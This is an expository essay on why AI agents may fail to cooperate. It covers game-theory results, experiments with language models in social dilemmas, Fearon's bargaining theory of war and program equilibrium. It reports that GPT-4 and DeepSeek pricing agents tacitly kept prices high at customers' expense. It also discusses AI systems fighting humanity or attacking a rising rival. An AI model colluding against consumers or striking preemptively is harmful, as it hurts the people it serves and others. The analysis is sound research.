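The only equilibrium is for both agents to choose 0. If both choose 7, an agent that drops to 6 lowers the quality of the service by 1 but raises its bonus from 2 to 4, so it gains 1 overall. The same is true at every level down to 1. At 0, neither agent can go lower, and one that went higher would lose its bonus and gain nothing, since the quality of the service would still be 0.

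Rational agents can arrive at level 0 by reasoning alone. An agent never chooses 7 because, whatever it expects of the other, some lower level is better. If it knows that the other is rational too, it can rule out 7 for both of them, and then 6 is never the best choice either. After seven such steps only 0 is left, and each agent gets 2 when both could have had 9. Two agents that stopped after two steps would choose 5 and get 7 each, so reasoning further about each other's rationality makes them worse off.

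The agents' goals can be even closer than this. With levels from 0 to 700 and the same bonus, an agent's payoff would never differ from the quality of the service by more than 4, yet 0 would remain the only equilibrium. An agent that undercuts a tie loses one step of quality and gains half the bonus, so it benefits only if half the bonus is larger than the smallest possible step down. If the bonus were 1 instead of 4, undercutting would lower the agent's payoff. Every level at which the agents matched would then be an equilibrium, and they would have to choose among them, as in the stag hunt.

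The example is deliberately extreme, since it gives a fixed prize for being lower by any margin. If an agent instead saved effort in proportion to the quality it gave up, and cared less about that effort than about the quality, it would have no reason to undercut. But the example still shows that an argument that AI systems will coordinate cannot treat "nearly the same goal" as equivalent to "the same goal". Developers might get two systems to agree on almost everything, and the systems could still end up at the worst level. Conitzer and Oesterheld add that common learning methods would lead agents to the same outcome, and that each agent could be serving its own users perfectly if the two sets of users disagreed slightly.

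### Meeting again

Game theorists usually reply that agents often meet more than once, so an agent that defects today may lose the other's cooperation tomorrow. We can see when this is enough to deter defection by returning to the two web agents from the Prisoner's Dilemma. They get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Suppose each agent cooperates until someone defects and then defects forever, a strategy called grim trigger.

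Let δ be the weight an agent gives to the next round relative to the current one. It can reflect impatience, or the probability that there will be a next round. Cooperating forever is worth 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + …, which adds up to 3/(1 − δ). Defecting now brings 5 once and 1 in every later round, worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation is at least as good when

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so δ must be at least 0.5. At exactly 0.5, both plans are worth 6. At 0.8, cooperating is worth 15 and defecting is worth 9. The threat is also believable, because an agent that expects the other to defect does best by defecting too.

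A family of results called the folk theorem generalises this. If a game repeats without a known end and the players care enough about the future, almost any combination of average payoffs the game can produce is possible in equilibrium, provided each player gets more than it could secure if all the others conspired against it. In the web agents' game, an agent can always secure 1 by defecting, so any achievable pair of average payoffs can occur in equilibrium if both are above 1.

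That includes 3 each, but also much worse outcomes. Two agents could cooperate in odd rounds and defect in even ones, averaging 2, with each defecting forever if the other departs from the pattern. Or A could defect every second round while B always cooperates, which gives A an average of 4 and B 1.5. If δ is 0.9, B does better by accepting this than by triggering permanent defection. And if each expects the other to defect in every round, defecting forever is an equilibrium however patient they are. Nothing in the theorem picks out the good equilibria, so repetition turns a dilemma into the selection problem of the previous section, with many more equilibria to choose from.

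Repeating a game can't encourage cooperation if the game happens only once, and Conitzer and Oesterheld give nuclear war as an example. It also fails if both agents know which round is the last. Neither has anything to lose by defecting in that round, so neither has a reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first.

Accidents can also end cooperation in large groups, as the fish farms illustrate. If all thousand farmers switched off their filters forever as soon as one did, each would keep the filter on for any δ above about 0.3. But suppose that each filter has a 0.1% chance of breaking in a given month and that nobody can tell a breakdown from cheating. There is then about a 63% chance that at least one filter breaks in the first month, which would end all cooperation. A more forgiving strategy would survive accidents but let some cheating go unpunished. Conitzer and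 Oesterheld describe a related fragility in a model where news of a defection spreads through a social network. Small changes in the conditions could reduce the set of players able to sustain cooperation from everyone to no one.

### AI models in social dilemmas

In experiments, language models sometimes defect and sometimes cooperate, and the description of the game makes a large difference. *GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang et al., 2026) used GPT-5.1 to turn a catalogue of AI risks into 1,535 short scenarios, each structured as a simple two-player game. In one, a defence minister must decide whether to accept limits on autonomous weapons while a rival decides the same. Fifteen models, none newer than late 2025, each played both sides. They reached the outcome with the highest total payoff in 61% of scenarios. In the 490 Prisoner's Dilemmas, both sides cooperated 47% of the time on average,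 with rates ranging from 98% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 2% for Grok 4.1 Fast.

When the researchers removed the stories and left only the payoffs, the models ended in mutual defection about 91% of the time on average. The models that cooperated in the stories were probably weighing the harm to everyone affected, rather than finding a better answer to the same game. If so, the listed payoffs did not describe their goals. The written reasoning of four models fits this explanation, since concern for total welfare was more common before good outcomes and payoff maximisation was more common before bad ones. Cobben and colleagues found no clear relationship between a model's general capability and its results. Good outcomes were 6 percentage points less common when different models played each other, and most of the loss fell on the most cooperative models.

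Two 2025 studies tested reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025), models played a public goods game once, in groups of four, with the pot doubled. The table gives the number of trials out of 100 in which each model contributed.

| Developer | Without extended reasoning | With extended reasoning |
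|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 96 (GPT-4o) | 20 (o1) |
| Google | 100 (Gemini 2.0 Flash) | 2 (its "Thinking" version) |
| DeepSeek | 23 (V3) | 0 (R1) |
| Anthropic | 99 (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 93 (the same model) |

Over ten rounds, groups of four GPT-4o agents earned 3,932 points on average, and groups of four o1 agents earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 agents earned more than the GPT-4o agents beside them, but groups with more o1 agents earned less in total. Theory predicts this pattern for a social dilemma. These results do not show that o1 would have failed in a game it knew to be repeated, because the researchers told the models only that future interactions were uncertain.

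The seven-agent experiment by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues gave more mixed results. Their agents played 15 rounds and could join a group whose members paid to reward or punish one another. Llama 3.3 70B contributed an average of 18.7 of its 20 tokens, while the reasoning model o1-mini contributed only 5.4. But another reasoning model, o3-mini, contributed more when it reasoned for longer, with 9.3 tokens at the low setting and 12.6 at the high one. Its earnings still fell from about 44 tokens a round to 37, less than the 40 that agents would get if none contributed or punished. This was probably because it punished more at the high setting, and each punishment cost the punisher 1 token and the target 3.

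In newer models, the gap between reasoning and non-reasoning versions may have closed, with both now defecting. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six recent models in four one-shot dilemmas, including a public goods game and a small version of the quality game. The models consistently defected, regardless of their size or whether they reasoned first. They often cooperated when the researchers changed the rules so that cooperating served each agent's own interest, for example by allowing binding contracts. Repeating the games also increased cooperation, but much less when agents kept meeting new partners. The models mostly justified their choices by their own payoffs, so their defection in the one-shot games looks like competent play rather than a failure to understand the games.

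### Four agents and room for two

Mori and Johnson (2026) reported in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* that more capable models can make a collective result worse. Their agents shared a limited resource, such as electricity or computing power. In the main comparison, four agents each decided in every round whether to request a unit, and the system overloaded if more than two did. Groups of larger models, such as GPT-4 Turbo and Claude Sonnet 4.5, overloaded it in 72.5% of rounds, and groups of smaller models in 53.8%. Four agents deciding by coin toss would have overloaded it in 31.25%.

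The researchers' explanation is that models that reason alike from the same history tend to make the same choice at the same time. In this game, an agent wants to request a unit when few others will, whereas in the public goods game one choice is best for an agent whatever the others do. The agents here therefore need to act differently from one another, and similar reasoning makes that harder.

But the scoring rule probably accounts for part of the overload. An agent gained a point if it requested a unit and the system held, or if it stayed out and the system overloaded. Otherwise it lost a point, so an agent that stayed out while the system held was penalised. If four rational agents all randomised so that none had a reason to change, each would request a unit about 65% of the time and the system would overload in about 57% of rounds. The smaller models came close to that rate. Only the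 larger models did clearly worse than individual incentives would predict, and Mori and Johnson caution that their runs also differed in other ways, such as the personalities assigned to the agents. In groups of three larger-model agents with room for one, the system overloaded in 25% of rounds when all were told to be cautious and 89% when all were told to be optimistic.

### Sellers that avoid a price war

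Competing sellers also face a social dilemma. Each can win customers by undercutting the others, but all of them earn less if everyone does. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) tested whether AI agents would undercut each other in this way. Two GPT-4 agents set prices for rival firms over 300 periods. Each saw both firms' past prices and its own sales and profit, and was instructed to maximise long-run profit. The agents could not communicate, and the researchers did not tell them to collude or that the rival was an AI system.

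With a production cost of 1, the equilibrium price in a single period was 1.47, and a monopolist owning both firms would have charged 1.92. The researchers ran the experiment 21 times with each of two sets of instructions. The first set mentioned that lower prices usually sell more, and the average price was about 1.69. The second instead repeated the importance of profit, which led to even higher prices and to profits close to a monopolist's. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues reran the experiment with the second set of instructions using GPT-5.2, which charged 1.79 on average.

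This is the best evidence here that AI agents can escape a social dilemma without an agreement, and part of the mechanism resembles what the theory of repeated games describes. The agents expressed concern about price wars in their written plans. To test whether such plans affected behaviour, the researchers reset earlier runs and replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then charged more. Agents also tended to lower their prices after their rival did.

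The agents' behavior matches theory only loosely, though. Under the instructions that led to the highest prices, when one firm cut its price by 10 cents, the other cut its own by only about 1 cent in the next period, which seems a weak deterrent. When the researchers gave the two firms different instructions, the agent that priced lower earned more. Telling the agents to prefer earlier profits to later ones left prices almost unchanged, at 1.685 compared with 1.689, although impatience should make the threat of a future price war less effective. The agents may be avoiding price wars partly out of a habit learned in training, which a more aggressive rival could exploit.

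The result also depends on the model. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1 and found prices above the one-period equilibrium in 76% of runs with the profit-focused instructions and 29% with the others. When the agents kept prices up, they avoided a coordination failure among themselves, but customers paid more than they would have if the sellers had undercut one another.

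## Hidden information, shifting power and rational conflict

The AI sellers in the pricing experiments avoided a price war although they couldn't talk to each other, whereas countries have diplomats and still go to war. This may be because leaders are irrational, or because they leave the costs of war to soldiers and citizens. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) set both explanations aside and asked why rational leaders who count every cost might still fight. The reasoning applies to any agents that can either share something or fight over it, including AI systems.

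War destroys value, so however the two sides divide things afterwards, both would have been better off agreeing to the same division beforehand. Powell (2006) calls this the inefficiency puzzle of war. Many familiar explanations of war don't address it. For example, a country may expect to gain more from a war than it loses, and there is no world government to stop it, but neither fact explains why the two sides failed to find a settlement that both preferred.

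### The bargaining range

Suppose A and B both claim a territory worth 1 to each. If they fight, the winner takes all of it. A would win with probability 0.6, and fighting would inflict losses worth 0.1 on each side. A's expected payoff from war is 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5, and B's is 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3.

A therefore prefers any share above 0.5 to fighting. B prefers any settlement that leaves it more than 0.3, and so gives A less than 0.7. Any split that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 is better for both than war. In general, if A wins with probability p and fighting itself causes losses of c_A to A and c_B to B, this range runs from p − c_A to p + c_B. Its width is the sum of the two losses, so the range exists whenever fighting causes any loss, however unequal the two sides are.

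This result assumes that the two sides can divide the prize and that there is one true probability that A would win. It also assumes that neither side likes gambling for its own sake, since a gambler could prefer a chance of winning the whole prize to a certain share. Fearon doubts that many leaders have been gamblers in this sense, though Hitler may be an exception. AI systems might be different, and Clifton lists a taste for risk among the preferences that would make conflict between them more likely.

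### A gamble on the other side's costs

Now suppose A doesn't know B's cost of war. It is 0.3 with probability 0.6 and 0.1 otherwise, and only B knows which. A makes one final demand, and B either accepts it or fights. If B's cost is 0.3, B expects 0.1 from war and will accept any share of at least 0.1. If B's cost is 0.1, B expects 0.3 from war and will fight if offered less.

| A demands | B with a cost of 0.3 | B with a cost of 0.1 | A's expected payoff |
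|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | accepts | accepts | 0.70 |
| 0.9 | accepts | fights | 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74 |

If A is rational, it demands 0.9 and accepts a 40% risk of war. If war comes, A expects 0.5 and B expects 0.3, although both would have preferred a settlement that gave A 0.6. This is a coordination failure, but A made no mistake given what it knew. The safe demand would have been better only if A had thought B was more likely to have the low cost than the high one.

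Intelligence could help by letting A estimate B's costs more accurately. If A knew them exactly, it would demand the most B would accept, and there would be no war. But B may use its own intelligence to hide its costs.

### Why B cannot simply say so

B could try to prevent the war by announcing that its cost is low. If A believed this, it would demand only 0.7. But then a B with a high cost would make the same announcement, because it would keep 0.3 of the territory instead of 0.1. A therefore learns nothing and demands 0.9 as before. Fearon proves that, in a more general version of the model, an announcement that costs nothing to make changes neither the demand nor the risk of war, as long as A doesn't pick its demand at random.

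One of Fearon's examples is the crisis that led to the First World War. On 21 July 1914, the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian threats against Serbia. Such warnings had little effect on German leaders, who knew Russia had a reason to issue them whether or not it meant to fight. Three days earlier, the German secretary of state had predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg".

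An announcement can be informative if it comes with a sacrifice or risk that a less determined state would not accept, such as mobilising an army. But such actions often work because they carry a real risk of war, so a rational state may have to risk the war it wants to avoid to show that it would fight. Fearon concludes that these signals don't generally eliminate the danger of war and can increase it.

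Military strength is also hard to reveal. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, whereas the Japanese chief of staff put the chances at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked immediately. Japan had much better intelligence about Russia's forces than Russia had about Japan's. Russia would have had no reason to believe Japan if it had simply praised its own army, and explaining its plan of attack might have stopped the plan from working.

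In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein expects information problems to be especially severe between AI systems and people, partly because AI capabilities are hard to measure and partly because AI systems and people may analyse information very differently. Two AI systems of similar design might analyse information similarly, but each could still find it hard to measure the other's capabilities.

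### When no negotiating procedure is good enough

War breaks out in the example partly because A can make a final demand. A mediator who always awarded A 0.6 would have kept the peace, since both sides prefer that split to fighting, whatever B's cost of war. But even clever agents may not always be able to design such a procedure.

In 1983, Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that this is not always possible, even in ordinary trade. Their theorem concerns one seller with one object and one possible buyer, under these assumptions:

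- Each knows what the object is worth to itself, but knows only the probabilities of the other's possible values.
- The two values are independent, so that neither trader's value is evidence about the other's.
- Each value can lie anywhere within some range, and the two ranges overlap, so it is uncertain whether a trade would be worthwhile.
- Both traders are risk-neutral, meaning that they care only about their average gain.

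Under these conditions, no procedure can make the trade happen exactly when the buyer values the object more than the seller does, unless it forces someone to take part or receives money from outside. The seller gains by exaggerating its value for the object, and the buyer gains by understating its own. To make honesty worthwhile, a fully efficient procedure would have to give each of them, in effect, the whole gain from the trade, which adds up to twice the gain the trade creates.

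If the buyer's and seller's values are each equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, even the best possible procedure lets them trade only when the buyer's value is at least 25 higher than the seller's. This wastes about 16% of the possible gains. More rational traders cannot recover the lost gains, because the theorem already assumes perfect rationality. But it also assumes that traders can only report their values, so it would not apply to agents that could prove them.

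War can pose the same problem if the hidden information is about strength. Suppose B is equally likely to be strong or weak. A would beat a weak B with probability 0.9 and a strong B with probability 0.1, and war costs each side 0.1. A strong B expects 0.8 from war, so any procedure that always avoids war must give it at least that much. A weak B would then claim to be strong and get the same. That would leave A with at most 0.2, but A expects 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 from fighting, so it would refuse to take part. Whether B is strong or weak, both sides would prefer some settlement to war, but no voluntary procedure that relies on B to report its own strength can always reach one.

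### A promise the stronger side will not keep

Rational agents can also fight when nothing is hidden, if one side is becoming stronger. In a two-year version of Fearon's model, A and B share land that yields a harvest worth 1 each year. If they fight, the winner takes every harvest from then on, and the war costs each side 0.1. A has a 20% chance of winning this year and an 80% chance next year.

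If B attacks now, it expects 0.8 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.5. If it waits, war next year would be worth only 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 to it, so B will have to give A 0.9 of that harvest. Even if A offers B all of this year's harvest, B ends up with only 1 + 0.1 = 1.1. B therefore attacks, and A expects only 0.2 × 2 − 0.1 = 0.3.

A and B would both prefer a deal in which B takes this year's whole harvest and 60% of next year's, for a total of 1.6 harvests to B and 0.4 to A. A would promise this today, but both know that next year A would do better by demanding 90% of the harvest. With these numbers, B attacks whenever A's chance of winning is about to more than double.

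B fears the peace it would have to accept once A is stronger, even if it is sure that A will never attack. Fearon sees this fear in Germany's willingness to risk war in 1914, since its leaders expected Russian military power to keep growing. Russia might have wanted to promise restraint in the Balkans, but nobody could have enforced the promise. A rising state can sometimes solve the problem by giving up part of its new strength, as European powers sometimes did when they let rivals make gains to match their own.

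Goldstein argues that AI systems could make such shifts larger and faster, because they may improve themselves and may gain abilities suddenly with more data and computing power. The argument concerns war between AI systems and humanity, but an AI system about to fall behind another would also be in B's position. Better foresight would not prevent an attack, because the system would attack in anticipation of falling behind. Preventing it would require the stronger system to be able to commit to its future behavior, which is a different ability from reasoning well.

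A large advantage from striking first can also make peace unstable. If whoever attacks first wins with probability 0.7, each side expects 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 from a surprise attack. The two sides cannot both have 0.6 of the prize, so under any split at least one has a reason to strike, even though both would prefer an equal split to war. Repeated interaction, which could sustain cooperation between the two web agents, may not help here because the victim might not survive to retaliate. Fearon thinks first-strike advantages are rarely this large and more often make war more likely by narrowing the bargaining range.

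The same difficulty arises when the thing in dispute is a source of power. In 1939, Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands, partly because it feared that Stalin would use them to press for more. Both sides had wanted to avoid the war that followed. AI systems dividing computing power might face a similar problem, since a system that gave some up could be weaker in the next negotiation.

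Fearon's remaining explanation is that some prizes, such as a throne, may be impossible to divide. He finds this less convincing, because the two sides can usually compensate the loser, take turns or draw lots. Mafia families have apparently used lotteries to allocate construction contracts. In the first example, a lottery that gave A a 60% chance of the territory would be better than war for both sides. But a lottery creates another commitment problem because, as Clifton points out, the loser has no reason to accept the result unless something binds it to do so. If A lost, it would get nothing by accepting and could expect 0.5 from fighting.

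### Is the list of causes complete?

Clifton extended Fearon's account into a list of ways that expected utility maximisers can reach an inefficient outcome. He claims that, apart from "a few implausible edge cases", the only causes are private information, inability to commit and miscoordination. In *Sufficient Conditions for Cooperation Between Rational Agents*, DiGiovanni and Clifton call this classification the first exhaustive one. The table includes the rarer cases.

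| Cause | Example |
|---|---|
| Private information that agents cannot or will not disclose | A demands 0.9 because B's cost may be high |
| Inability to commit | The Prisoner's Dilemma, or an attack on a rising rival |
| Miscoordination | Two agents commit themselves to incompatible demands |
| Rarer: a prize that agents can neither divide nor allocate by lot | Two claimants to one throne |
| Rarer: settling on a bad equilibrium when a good one exists | Both hunters choose Hare |
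| Rarer: fear of agents that punish cooperation | An agent defects in case the other attacks cooperators |

Miscoordination is missing from Fearon's list because he assumes that agents will find an efficient equilibrium if there is one. To see how they might not, suppose two agents each commit to demanding either 0.6 or 0.4 of a prize before learning what the other has done. If both demand 0.6, they fight and get 0.1 each. Otherwise, each gets what it demanded. An agent expects to do better by demanding 0.6 if it thinks the other is more than 60% likely to demand 0.4. If both think this, they fight. Being able to make binding commitments doesn't prevent the fight, since each has bound itself to a demand that the other won't accept.

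Clifton's argument for completeness starts with agents in equilibrium, where each is right about the others' strategies. In 2010, Ehud Kalai and colleagues studied games without private information in which agents can randomise together and make their commitments depend on one another's. In these games, any efficient outcome that gives every agent more than it could secure alone is possible in equilibrium. So if a game has only bad equilibria, the agents must lack one of these abilities, or some of them must be keeping information private. If the game also has good equilibria, the agents may still have settled on a bad one.

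The other possibility is that some agent is wrong about another's strategy. Then either the agents are aiming at different good equilibria, or at least one of them is not aiming at a good equilibrium.

This division covers many cases, but the boundary between main causes and rare ones is doubtful. Clifton thinks agents are unlikely to settle together on a bad equilibrium when a good one is available. Yet in a study by Anand and colleagues, simple trial-and-error investors did so when they all left a fund that would have paid them more if they had all stayed. The indivisible prize arguably doesn't belong on the list, because if compensation, taking turns and lotteries are all impossible, there may be no outcome that both sides prefer to fighting, and then the fight is not inefficient. Clifton makes the same point in a note but still includes the case in his full list.

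The list also seems to omit one cause of conflict, which is that agents with the same information can hold different beliefs. Suppose A and B have the same information, but each believes it would win a war with probability 0.9. If the prize is worth 1 and fighting reduces each side's payoff by 0.1, each expects 0.8 from war, and no division gives both of them that much. Disclosure would not help because neither is hiding anything, and a binding contract would not help because they would not agree on its terms. After the war, both would wish they had reached the same division without fighting. Clifton requires only that agents maximise expected utility given their own beliefs, and both of these agents do. His list is therefore close to complete only for agents whose beliefs would agree if they had the same evidence.

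### Can rational agents disagree about who would win?

Many theorists would reply that two fully rational agents could not disagree in this way. They assume that the agents have a common prior, meaning that both assign the same probability to something before seeing any evidence. If two agents have the same prior, see the same evidence and reason perfectly, they must reach the same conclusion. Fearon accepts this standard, which he takes from John Harsanyi, and treats disagreement between equally informed leaders as a sign of limited rationality.

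Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that if two rational agents have a common prior, and their current estimates of an event's probability are common knowledge between them, those estimates must be equal, even if the agents have seen different evidence. In 2000, Jonathan Kirshner used this reasoning to object to explanations of war that rely on rational disagreement about relative strength. He argued that fully rational parties with common priors should not disagree about who would win.

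To see why, suppose A and B each start out thinking they have a 50% chance of winning a war. Each then secretly runs a test that identifies the eventual winner correctly 80% of the time. A's test favours A and B's favours B, so each now gives itself an 80% chance. With war costing 0.1 each, both expect 0.7 from fighting, and no split can give both that much. If they honestly compared results, the two tests would cancel out and both would go back to 50%. Any split that gave each side between 0.4 and 0.6 would then be better than war for both.

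The two sides would not compare their test results honestly. Each would want the other to think that its test went well, so each would report a favourable result whatever the test had found. Aumann's theorem rules out disagreement only once the agents' estimates are common knowledge, and private information prevents war-prone agents from reaching that point. They can therefore still disagree because of what they keep secret.

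Agents can sometimes learn from each other's actions instead. Suppose an equal split is on offer and war happens only if both refuse it. A can reason that B would refuse only if B's test had favoured B. If war did happen, the two tests would cancel out, and fighting would be worth 0.4 to A, less than the 0.5 from accepting. So A accepts, despite its favourable test. But if A can start a war alone, war no longer implies that B refused, so A still gives itself an 80% chance of winning, and attacking is worth 0.7.

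Political scientists disagree about how far this reasoning extends. Slantchev and Tarar (2010), in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*, respond to a proof that, in one class of models, mutual optimism can never cause war in equilibrium. The example suggests why the choice of model matters, since the same tests lead to peace if both sides must choose war, but to war if one side can start it alone.

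Historical evidence gives Kirshner's objection some support. If leaders reasoned as the theory requires, a rival's refusal to back down would sometimes make them less confident of winning. Fearon knew of no clear case of this in any international crisis, although leaders often revise their views of how willing a rival is to fight. He suggested that limited rationality may therefore cause more disagreements about strength than private information does. If so, perfectly rational leaders would have avoided some real wars.

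Agents with a common prior would not have avoided all of these conflicts. In the example where A gambled on B's costs, the two sides agreed that A would win with probability 0.6, and in the example of the two harvests they agreed about everything. Being rational, in the sense of maximising expected utility, also doesn't guarantee a common prior. AI systems that different companies trained on different data might start from different assumptions without making any mistake in their reasoning.

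### Bias in a lawsuit

Experiments on legal disputes show more clearly the failures that irrationality does cause. In *Creating Convergence*, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) asked 49 pairs of business students to negotiate over a road accident. One student in each pair played an injured motorcyclist suing for $100,000, and the other the driver. Both read the same 27 pages of evidence and knew that the other had read them too. Each side lost $5,000 in legal fees for every five minutes without a settlement. Pairs that had not settled after half an hour received the decision of a judge who had read the same evidence and awarded $30,560.

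Before negotiating, the students predicted the judge's award, with a reward for accuracy. In the ordinary version, the motorcyclists' predictions were $21,783 higher than the drivers' on average, and 35% of pairs failed to settle. When students first had to list the weaknesses of their own case, the average gap fell to $4,676, and only 4% of pairs failed to settle.

Both students in a pair had the same evidence, so private information about the case could not explain their different predictions. Babcock and colleagues attribute the gap to self-serving bias, a tendency to interpret evidence in one's own favour. Removing this one bias seems to have prevented most of the failures in this setting, although the groups were small. About nine of 26 pairs failed in one group and one of 23 in the other.

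In earlier work, the researchers had told participants about the bias, but this changed neither its size nor the number of settlements. Participants expected the other side to be biased but seemed to think they were immune themselves. An AI system that could describe human biases accurately might likewise still have some of its own. Clifton warns that systems trained on human preferences could learn tendencies towards conflict that people would not endorse on reflection.

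*Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (Autor, 2006) describes an earlier experiment with the same case that tested when the bias arises. Some participants learned which side they were on before reading the evidence, and others only afterwards. *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* (Hippel and Hoeppner, 2019) repeated the experiment, and participants who knew their role from the start again settled less often. But the difference was much smaller than in the original, and a statistical analysis that combined the evidence favoured no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner still considered the replication successful, because the results pointed in the same direction and biased weighing of the legal arguments accounted for the difference they found.

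*Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews a study that also found self-serving judgements of fairness outside the laboratory, in negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania.

These studies support the common view that irrationality causes some coordination failures, and the 1997 experiment suggests that it can cause most of them when both sides have the same facts. But that figure is weak evidence of what share of real disputes rationality would resolve, because the researchers removed the private information that Fearon's theory relies on. Two unbiased parties could still end up in court if one had evidence that the other had not seen.

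## Agents that can read each other's code and bind themselves

Many of the failures described so far happen because agents cannot prove what they know or make binding promises. Software may be better than people at both. A program's code determines what it will do, and another program can read that code before deciding how to act. This is the strongest reason to expect AI systems to coordinate where equally rational people would fail, and Yudkowsky relies on it.

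### A program that cooperates only with its copy

Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, started from John von Neumann's observation that a computer program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. Suppose the owners of the two web agents from the Prisoner's Dilemma each submit a program that will choose once between cooperating and defecting. Each program can read the other. One owner submits this rule:

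*If the other program is identical to this one, cooperate. Otherwise, defect.*

If the other owner submits the same program, both programs cooperate and each owner gets 3. If the other owner submits anything else, this program defects and that owner gets at most 1. Neither owner gains by switching, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium even though the agents meet only once. Tennenholtz called this a program equilibrium.

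B's program responds to the program that A's owner submits, so the earlier argument for defection no longer applies.

Tennenholtz proved a more general result, much like the folk theorem for repeated games. Programs can sustain in equilibrium any outcome that the players could reach by each choosing an action, perhaps at random, as long as every player gets at least what it could secure if the others conspired against it. The programs do this by punishing any player who submits a different program. The result shares the folk theorem's drawback of allowing bad equilibria too, such as two programs that always defect.

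Cooperating only with exact copies is fragile. If one owner adds a comment to the code or writes the same rule in another programming language, both programs defect. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, compared a population of such programs to "an all-out war between incompatible cliques". An owner could add a list of other acceptable programs, but someone would have to write it in advance.

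Another approach is for each program to run the other and copy what it does. But if both do this, neither ever finishes, because each simulation starts another inside it. In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2018) solved this by having the program sometimes skip the simulation at random. With a small probability it simply cooperates, and otherwise it copies what the other program does against it.

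Suppose that probability is 5%. When two such programs meet, each level of simulation has a 5% chance of being the last, so the simulation ends after about 20 levels on average. The program at the last level always cooperates, and the programs at every level above copy that choice. Against a program that always defects, Oesterheld's program cooperates only 5% of the time, so the defector averages a payoff of 1.2 instead of the 3 it would get by cooperating. Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's previous move.

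### Cooperating because of a proof

Barasz, Yudkowsky and colleagues studied FairBot, a program that searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof and defects otherwise. No other program can exploit it as long as its axioms are sound, meaning they can prove only true statements.

The outcome is less obvious when two FairBots meet. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, so it seems they could consistently both cooperate or both defect. A theorem by the logician Martin Löb settles the question. It applies to any statement S in a system of axioms that includes ordinary arithmetic. If the system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true", then it can prove S.

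Let S be the statement "both FairBots cooperate with each other".

1. A proof of S would include a proof that the second FairBot cooperates. The first FairBot would find that proof and cooperate.
2. A proof of S would also include a proof that the first FairBot cooperates, so the second would cooperate too.
3. Therefore, if S is provable, S is true. This follows from the two programs' code alone, so it is itself provable.
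4. By Löb's theorem, S is provable.
5. Each FairBot finds the proof, and both cooperate.

Step 4 can look like a trick, since no earlier step established that either FairBot cooperates. The proof of Löb's theorem uses a statement L that refers to itself, which logicians know how to construct in arithmetic. L says "if L is provable, then S is true". Suppose that L is provable. Anyone can check a proof mechanically, so it is also provable that L is provable. Combining this with L gives a proof of S, and by step 3, S is then true. So if L is provable, S is true. This is L itself, so the argument has proved L, and a proof of L gives a proof of S.

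The good outcome depends on how the programmers wrote the rule. Suppose instead that each program searched for a proof that the other would defect, defected if it found one, and cooperated otherwise. By the same argument, with "defect" in place of "cooperate", both would find a proof and defect. Both rules seem reasonable, and the programs that defect can reason as well as the ones that cooperate.

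FairBots can cooperate even if their programmers used different languages or somewhat different axioms. A real program can't search forever, but Barasz and colleagues point out that the result still holds if each FairBot checks every proof up to a large enough length. They acknowledge that such programs are often very inefficient.

FairBot cooperates with a program that always cooperates, even though it could get 5 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which, before cooperating, also requires a proof that the other program would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, but defects against programs that always cooperate. They looked for a useful sense in which some program of this kind would be the best possible, but ran into several obstacles.

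### What conditional commitments make possible

Code is only one way to make a commitment that depends on someone else's. In *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency*, Kalai, Kalai and colleagues give the example of a divorce structured as a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each spouse can hire a tough lawyer, who is always aggressive, or a flexible one, who cooperates only if the other side's lawyer is flexible too. If the lawyers know each other's type, hiring a flexible one is the best choice whatever the other spouse does.

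Some conditional commitments contradict each other. If two shops each promise to undercut any competitor by $50, no pair of prices keeps both promises. Kalai and colleagues avoid this by letting each commitment depend on the other player's commitment, but not on that player's final action. Players can also decline to commit. Kalai and colleagues proved the result behind Clifton's list of the causes of conflict. In any finite two-player game without private information, suitable commitments can produce any achievable outcome in equilibrium, as long as it gives each player at least what that player could secure alone.

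The theorem covers outcomes that require a lottery. Suppose two firms are deciding whether to enter a market. A firm that enters alone gets 10, two that both enter get 1 each, and a firm that stays out gets nothing. If the firms randomised separately, each could average at most about 2.8. Drawing lots for the market would raise the average to 5 each, but the loser would then want to enter anyway. Kalai and colleagues have each firm submit a number between 0 and 1 along with its commitment. The commitment devices add the two numbers, drop the whole-number part and use the remaining fraction to pick the winner. If one firm chooses its number at random, the other cannot influence the odds. The devices then carry out the decision, so the loser cannot enter.

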